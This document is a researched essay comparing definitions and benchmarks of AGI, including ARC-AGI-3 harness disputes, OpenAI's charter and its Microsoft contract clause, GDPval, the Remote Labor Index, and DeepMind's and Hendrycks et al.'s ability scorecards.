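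OpenAI had complained in July that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that a fair test should use these settings because its own products do. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large effect when it tested Astra on private games.

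The foundation had good reasons for its original policy. One harness with strategies made for the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. A score like that 97.1% mostly reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter only manages the model's memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization", which does not match ARC Prize's description.

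Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it has to rely on its own notes, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which adds OpenAI's memory management. Neither score measures the model alone, because something has to carry information from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under, because human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. Sol's score is properly compared with Astra's 62.7%, since both come from the Standard harness.

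ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, which in effect requires a general system to take good enough notes. This requirement is defensible, but people did not have to meet it, and it goes beyond ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost far more. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covers one attempt at each of the 55 games. Human testers cost roughly $13 per attempt, before bonuses. A definition like Wang's would have to take the cost into account.

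### When the easy tasks run out

ARC Prize also has an informal criterion for AGI, which is met when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is why the foundation keeps making new versions of ARC-AGI. It says each one measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap a moving target.

The criterion says that no task of a certain kind exists. This covers an open set of tasks, so a failure to find one might only mean that people haven't looked hard enough or in the right place. Designers who search for weaknesses are more likely to find them than testers who draw tasks at random, but their search doesn't produce a failure rate, as a test on 300 random leases does. The criterion also doesn't define "easy". In the games, a task counted as easy enough if two out of ten people finished it.

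The criterion also covers tasks other than grid puzzles and games. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to enter a kitchen it has never seen and make coffee. Most adults could do this, so a system that solved every ARC-AGI game but failed in the kitchen would not meet the criterion. A system could also meet the criterion and still be unable to do work that people find hard, such as surgery or drafting a lease, unless it could learn that work as well as people do.

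When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and each action has a predictable effect, which is often untrue outside a game. The foundation calls the test a measure of progress towards AGI, but it first gave this warning before any model had come close to passing, so it was not raising its standard in response to high scores.

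In 2019, Chollet predicted that a program with human-level performance on his puzzles could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations. He called it highly speculative and compared it to earlier hopes that a champion chess program would reveal how people think. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown scores on his test predict performance at anything else.

For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Most people would find both very hard, so these tests would no longer follow the rule that tasks should be easy for humans.

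## OpenAI's definition by economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on work that people pay for, whereas ARC Prize picks puzzles that ordinary people find easy, whether or not anyone would pay for the answers. In 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used almost the same wording, which gave both companies a financial interest in what it means.

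### The charter's wording

OpenAI does not specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. The phrase can't mean no supervision, because most employees have a manager who assigns their work and checks some of it. A reasonable reading is that the system needs no more supervision than a person in the same job. If a lawyer has to check every line of the leases a model drafts, the model would fall short, unless the firm checks its junior staff's work just as closely.

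The charter refers to "systems", in the plural. A thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, could together outperform humans at most work, although none would be general. The contract with Microsoft refers to "a highly autonomous system", which rules out such a collection unless it counts as one system.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match", but OpenAI does not say whether it refers to quality, speed or cost. If a translation program makes slightly more mistakes than a professional translator but costs a thousandth as much, it outperforms the translator on a holiday brochure, but probably not on a peace treaty. Some jobs leave little room for better quality. A careful cashier already gives the right change nearly every time, so a machine could outperform the cashier only on speed or cost. People at a live concert pay partly to hear a person play, which a machine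 cannot offer.

"Humans" is as ambiguous as "human-level". For paid work, the sensible comparison is with whoever would otherwise get the job, but the charter does not say so.

"Economically valuable work" covers more than paid work if it includes looking after one's own children, which is valuable but unpaid. It also includes physical work unless the definition excludes it, as METR's does. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI describes AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system without a body could meet that description even if it couldn't do physical work such as mending a roof.

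### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" based on paid jobs. Under this test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. These include physical jobs, such as the maid and housekeeping cleaner listed in Nilsson's lecture slides.

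Nilsson's test is easier than OpenAI's definition in that a program only has to do a job acceptably, not better than people do it. But it is also harder, because it covers "the jobs" that people ordinarily do, not just most of them. Surveys that ask AI experts when machines could do every occupation use a similarly strict standard. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. That ranking is plausible, because a new graduate is still unqualified for most jobs.

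Nilsson also claimed that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. OpenAI's definition relies on the converse, that systems which do most paid work are AGI. This is less certain, because a collection of special-purpose machines might do most of that work. Nilsson recognised this possibility and urged researchers to build general systems that could be taught any of thousands of jobs. However, a test of the finished work would not show whether it was done by a general system or by many special-purpose ones.

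### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Kinds of task | Hours a year | Hourly wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | 60 | 30,000 | $20 | $600,000 |
| Skilled office work | 15 | 20,000 | $60 | $1,200,000 |
| Physical work | 25 | 50,000 | $24 | $1,200,000 |

A system might outperform people at all routine office work and nothing else. Whether it does "most" economically valuable work depends on what the evaluator counts and whether they include physical work.

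| Measure | Share of all work | Share of office work |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 60% | 80% |
| Hours | 30% | 60% |
| Wages | 20% | 33% |

If "most" means more than half, the system counts as an AGI in three of the six cells. The charter doesn't specify which cell to use, although "economically valuable" suggests weighting by money, the measure on which this system scores lowest.

Another weakness of counting kinds of task is that the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. If the analyst merged the 60 routine tasks into 15 broader ones, the system would do 15 of 55 kinds, or 27%. Hours and wages don't change when an analyst regroups the tasks. But wages depend on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful the work is, and they give unpaid work no weight.

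### Paid work changes when machines do it

In the example, employers would soon stop paying people $20 an hour for routine office work. Suppose the system does it for a hundredth of the old cost, $6,000 a year. Total spending on work then falls to $2,406,000, and the system's share falls from 20% to about 0.25%. A measure based on current spending would therefore give the system's work much less weight because it had become cheap, even though the system was as capable as before.

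People who lose routine jobs will also look for other work, and they will tend to find work that machines still do badly. If the definition refers to whatever people are paid for at the time, it therefore becomes harder to meet as the system takes over more jobs. For example, Turing expected a machine to take over the work of the clerks called computers. That occupation no longer exists, so electronic computers get no credit for doing its work under a definition based on present jobs.

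An evaluator could fix the list of jobs and their weights at some date, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the charter. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. A fixed list keeps the test the same, but it goes out of date. Twenty years later, a system might be able to do most of the work of 2018 but little of the work people need by then. The choice of date would also affect the result, and OpenAI doesn't specify one.

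### The definition in a contract

In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft to help raise the large sums it needed for computing. The two companies then needed a way to tell when a technology was no longer "pre-AGI". Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used the definition from OpenAI's charter, changed from plural to singular.

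The phrase did not give the companies a test for AGI, but OpenAI had a procedure for deciding. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's statement that the six members of its non-profit board would determine when it had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. A board vote could settle whether a system was AGI, but it did not make the definition any clearer. The procedure also left the decision to one side of the contract, so OpenAI's board could withhold the company's most valuable technology from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring AGI.

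A later agreement reportedly added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a 2023 contract that OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed. Under that contract, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder, summarising the same report, says this condition applied in addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

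It is easier to check whether a company has made $100 billion in profit than whether a system does most of the world's work. But judging whether a system has "the ability to generate" such profits requires a forecast, so the two companies could still have disagreed about it. Reaching that amount is also weak evidence of generality. The threshold applied to total profits, so a popular enough narrow product might reach it by earning $10 billion a year for ten years. A very capable system that OpenAI sold at cost would earn no profit, although that might not prove it lacked the ability to do so.

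The condition makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI before its systems could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed. That amount could be large. In its coverage of the trial, California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. The coverage does not connect this target to the definition of AGI, but if the two were linked, the profit required for AGI would double within four years, since 1.2^4 is about 2.07, without any change in what the systems had to do.

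### The expert panel and the 2026 amendment

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the experts or state the criteria they would use. OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone whether the company had achieved AGI, but OpenAI still controlled the timing because the panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration.

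The agreement also reduced what depended on the verdict. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Three of its benefits could still end with AGI:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering access to it through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service
- its share of OpenAI's revenue, which would continue until the panel verified AGI
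- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first

OpenAI therefore had reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had reason to want a strict panel. Using independent experts is a sensible response to that conflict of interest. But the experts would still have had to decide whether to count tasks, hours or wages, so two honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts on the system in the example above.

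In a joint statement with OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Two months later, the companies changed the terms that depended on them. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but became non-exclusive immediately, and OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud.

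Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and notes that The Verge, a technology news site, agrees. The financial terms support this conclusion, because the payments and the exclusive licence no longer depend on AGI. However, the announcement does not mention the panel or what happens to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which were due to expire after 2030 in any case. When Greg Brockman claimed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, his statement could not end the revenue payments. A year earlier, a verified declaration might have ended them.

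OpenAI was giving the term less prominence by then. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new set of principles from Altman, also published in April, focuses less on a future AGI and more on present concerns than the charter did. Another commitment in the charter also depends on the definition. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. To apply that trigger, OpenAI would have to forecast when a rival's system will outperform humans at most economically valuable work, although there is no agreed way to tell when that has happened.

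### GDPval

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, is the closest thing to a test of the charter's definition. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. OpenAI chose the occupations in those sectors that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer, such as law, accounting and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A typical task is to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation, and takes an expert about seven hours.

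Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or whether they are equally good. At the release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was rated at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

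These percentages include ties, so a model that tied with the expert on every task would score 100% without outperforming anyone. A score above 50% therefore does not show that a model meets the charter's standard, even on these tasks. The comparison is otherwise demanding, because the experts have much more experience than the average worker.

The 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public are a large enough sample to be informative. If the tasks were independent, a success rate of 83% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. How the designers chose the tasks matters more than the sample size. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in US wages. A system that did all of their work would be doing less than a third of US paid work, measured by wages, unless it could also do other jobs.

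GDPval also covers only part of each occupation. Every task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and the model cannot ask the client what they meant. A lawyer has to find out what the client wants, negotiate with the other side and remember the case for months. Success at writing briefs is good evidence about one part of that job but little evidence about the rest. GDPval also has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so the overall score does not weight occupations by hours or wages.

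### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, uses whole freelance projects. Freelancers supplied work they had already done for pay, along with the client's brief and files. The index has 240 projects in 23 categories from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Many are in design, video, audio, architecture and game development. The projects took people about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. The index leaves out jobs that require working in a team or talking with the client.

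Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In the original results, Manus, an AI agent that can use a computer, did best, succeeding on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The systems tested were from late 2025, so this result is not a reliable guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

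The two benchmarks appeared only a month apart, so progress between them does not explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, and many require a finished animation or 3D model instead of a document. One faulty file can make a project useless to a client. Depending on which benchmark an evaluator had, they might have thought that AI systems could do nearly half of all computer work or almost none of it.

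Freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy, so the Remote Labor Index is even less representative of "most economically valuable work" than GDPval. Neither includes roofing or bedside nursing. But every project had a price, so the researchers could also add up the value of the work that each system completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which together were worth less than $2,000 out of about $144,000, or under 1.4% of the total value.

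## Scorecards of human abilities from DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues

A definition based on paid work leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as comforting a friend. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this objection to OpenAI's definition in "Levels of AGI" (2023). They proposed rating AI systems against people on a wide range of cognitive tasks, whether or not the work is paid. In 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%.

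### Google DeepMind's levels

DeepMind's scheme rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The examples in the table come from Morris and colleagues and mostly date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
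| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Testers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids the problem with Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", who cannot perform surgery. But someone has to decide who counts as having a skill. A chess program might beat 90% of people who know the rules but only 20% of tournament players, which would make it Expert against the first group and below Competent against the second.

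"Competent" is also a higher standard than it sounds. Hardly anyone can match the median violinist, the median lawyer and the median Finnish speaker at their respective skills, so probably no human would reach the median on most cognitive tasks.

Morris and colleagues based the levels on six principles drawn from a review of nine earlier definitions and related ideas. They hold that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. They also hold that the definition should require performance as well as generality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called language models AGI because of the range of things they could do, but Morris and colleagues answer that a model that attempts mathematics and is often wrong does not yet perform well enough.

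The tasks should be cognitive and not require a robot body. They should include metacognitive tasks, such as knowing when to ask for help and learning new skills, the ability Chollet bases his whole definition on. Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough, even if legal or safety concerns keep it off the market. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are hard to mark automatically. A definition should also describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

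Morris and colleagues define AGI in stages, which lets them fit rival definitions on one scale. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, OpenAI's at Exceptional and several others, including Legg's, at Competent. OpenAI's placement is hard to justify, since a system could outperform the ordinary worker in most jobs without reaching the 99th percentile that Exceptional requires. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of its definition.

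### How many tasks are "most"?

A system earns a level by reaching it on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not specify what share counts as most. In one place they accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark. They also predict that the required share will be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI under a simple majority, but not under the 90% rule they mention as a possibility.

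They also write that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this would require an AGI to do all such tasks rather than "most", as ARC Prize's informal criterion for AGI does.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality as well as performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that DeepMind's scheme treats generality as binary, and they propose five levels instead. The objection is fair because DeepMind's table has no obvious place for a system at the 90th percentile on a third of all cognitive tasks, which is too broad to be called narrow but doesn't cover "most" tasks.

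Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark because they thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one paper and wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, they suggested a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They argued that if a system keeps passing, its remaining failures will eventually be too unusual to matter in practice. Whether this is true depends on who writes the new tasks. If testers add only exam questions, a system could keep passing while nobody notices that it forgets every conversation as soon as it ends.

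In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, and therefore "Emerging AGI" overall. They posted a revised version in September 2025 that renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional", but the sentence with the rating is still dated 2023. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites the revision as evidence that DeepMind did not yet see Competent AGI. Because that sentence was not revised, it is weak evidence of DeepMind's view, and it is not evidence about the models of late 2026.

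### DeepMind's framework of 2026

In March 2026, a DeepMind group that again included Morris and Legg published a plan for the missing measurements, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

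Testers would give a system private tasks for each of ten faculties, after an independent third party had checked the tasks. They would give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

The people in the sample would be adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population. This sets a much lower bar than the 2023 comparison with skilled adults, because a system can outscore the median school-leaver on medical questions and still do much worse than the median doctor. The new scheme is stricter in another way. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence, whereas the 2023 levels require only "most" tasks.

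Few people would pass that test. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2^10 = 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People's abilities tend to go together, though, and if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. A system above the median in all ten faculties would therefore have more even abilities than a typical adult.

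Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would make a system an AGI. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile in every faculty, they would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no sample of tasks captures everything people can do. Their paper shows profiles for three imaginary systems but scores no real ones. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, to build evaluations that would help fill the gaps.

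### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. The group set out to measure human-level ability, not economic value, and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

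Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose psychologists give thousands of people a vocabulary test, a general knowledge quiz and two kinds of pattern puzzle. If people who know many words also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at the other, the psychologists infer two underlying abilities, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning about new problems.

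Over a century of such studies produced a hierarchy with three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as working memory and processing speed. The top layer is general intelligence, or g, which explains why people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human cognition, but also cite published criticism of it.

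### How a domain earns its ten points

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. They divide each domain into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. In science, a system gets one point for knowing one of physics, chemistry or biology, and two for knowing any two. Top marks in the relevant Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for college credit, are enough to show that the system knows a subject, as long as it has not memorised the answers.

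Induction accounts for four of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning. Testers measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the system must find the missing piece of a pattern. They present the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, and each version is worth up to two points. A system scores zero below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two at the 90th or above. The one point for adaptation comes from a card-sorting test, in which the system must work out an unstated rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes.

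Many well-educated adults would lose points on this test. Full marks require multivariate calculus and a 90th-percentile score on Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not someone who merely has a degree. Burnell and colleagues object that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

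The table shows the points Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
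| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

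Retrieval includes four points for not making things up. For example, testers might ask about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. Both models got zero for this part. GPT-5 also got zero for storage because it kept essentially nothing from one session to the next.

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for these two models. Todd expected GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to do better in a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. He gave no measured score for it.

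### Average or minimum

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage scores 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would suffer from "amnesia". It might draft an excellent lease in one sitting, but the next morning it would not know who the client was. It does not match an adult in every domain, although 90% sounds nearly human.

Under their definition, the system is not an AGI, because only a score of 100% qualifies. Each domain is worth at most ten points, so a system scores 100% only if it earns full marks in every domain. At that pass mark, using the average domain score or the lowest one always gives the same result. The two measures can still differ on how far a system is from AGI, and if the pass mark were lowered to 90%, a system could pass on its average but fail on its lowest score.

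Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so that brilliance in mathematics should not make up for a missing memory. He replaces the average with a family of means,

M_p = [(s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

where s_1 to s_n are the scores in n domains and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, in which the scores are multiplied together before taking the nth root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. The table compares two systems.

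| System | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine domains, 10% in memory storage | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 79% in all ten domains | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The uneven system is 12 points ahead on the average and 26 points behind on the harmonic mean. Fourati averages M_p over all p from −1 to 1 to get a single score, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He lists GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the published total.

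The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His published figures match a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, his formula would give GPT-5 about 36%, although nobody could tell those two levels of memory apart in a test. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, but his measure would more than double, to about 55%.

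Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 and his measure use different scales, and ARC-AGI-2's puzzles do not test whether a system remembers anything from the day before.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring systems by their weakest results. A system's score in each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests for that family, and it must reach a threshold in every family to attain a level. This prevents a strong result from hiding a weak one, but adding more sets of tests can only make the standard harder or leave it unchanged. A strict minimum can also fail people who clearly have general intelligence. For example, a deaf adult would get almost no points for auditory processing, so their overall score would be near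 zero.

Fourati's best argument is that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point by comparing a mind to an engine with a defective part. But how much a defect matters depends on the task. Lacking long-term memory does little harm to a system that answers one-off questions, but it makes a system useless for managing a case over three months. Whatever formula we use to combine the ten scores, we can't judge how serious the gap is without assuming something about how often people need each kind of work.

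### Weights, validity and graders

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% because equal weights favour breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. This helps anyone comparing two systems, but headline writers are likely to quote the total.

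A more serious difficulty is that the tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from Raven's puzzles because people who solve them well also tend to do well on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this correlation may not hold for AI systems. They therefore treat the puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning and not as a sign of overall intelligence, and they cite the same uncertainty as a reason for equal weights. Morris and colleagues had similarly advised researchers in 2023 to check whether psychological tests suit machines before using them in a benchmark.

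Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that many abilities of AI systems improve together as the computing power used to train them increases. All the models could still lack the same ability, even though this pattern may look like a machine version of g. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven domains, yet both got zero for memory storage. A psychologist could safely assume that a person with GPT-5's results in mathematics was able to remember the previous day.

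Memory also raises the question of what counts as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe external search and long context windows, which let a model take in whole documents at once, as "contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they recognise that a history quiz then measures search rather than memory. Under a purely behavioural definition, a system that writes down a client's name and looks it up the next day has remembered it, just as a person with a diary has. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over weeks. Testers could check the second claim by running the memory test for weeks.

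Graders can also disagree, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions. They expect different people to give different scores and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. Without a fixed set, developers cannot simply train on the questions, and graders can switch to better tests as they appear. But a definition whose result depends on the grader is not fully operational. A few points of disagreement hardly matter when a system scores 57%, but near the top, a grader who finds a synthetic voice slightly robotic can deny a system the last point it needs to count as an AGI.

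### From endless tasks to ten abilities

Both schemes avoid an endless list of tasks by measuring the abilities that tasks require. Drafting a lease, for example, takes reading, writing, legal knowledge, reasoning and memory. If testers have measured each of these, they can hope to predict how well a system will draft a lease without testing it on that task. The same few measurements would apply to many tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

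For that to work, the list must include every ability that the tasks need. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and use examples specific to English. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark. Noticing what a client has failed to mention might be one of them.

The measurements must also be fine enough to show weaknesses within a faculty. Burnell and colleagues put knowledge of facts and memory of particular events in the same faculty. If testers simply average the results within it, an encyclopaedic knowledge of history can hide an inability to recall yesterday's meeting, just as an average across faculties can hide a weak faculty. Testers can divide the faculty further, but each division makes the list longer.

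Finally, a system that has each ability must also be able to use them together. People who read well and reason well can usually reason about what they have read, but a machine might pass separate tests of reading and reasoning and fail when a task requires both. To test for this, Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks that need several abilities, such as answering questions about a film, and Burnell and colleagues added problem solving and social cognition. These tests still cover only some of the possible combinations. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a three-month job might need all ten.

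Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have not yet established how scores in the ten faculties relate to performance in real work. They recommend testing a system directly on any job people intend to give it, so a law firm would still have to test it on leases.

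## Task lists written to settle forecasts and bets

A law firm that wants to know whether a system can draft leases can set its own test and act on the result. But two people who bet on when AGI will arrive have to agree on whether it has arrived, and the loser has a reason to argue. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Its terms required "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had been reached. One commenter wanted to bet but rejected those terms, saying such experts are biased. Ideally, a stranger with no opinion about AGI could settle the bet by looking up the facts.

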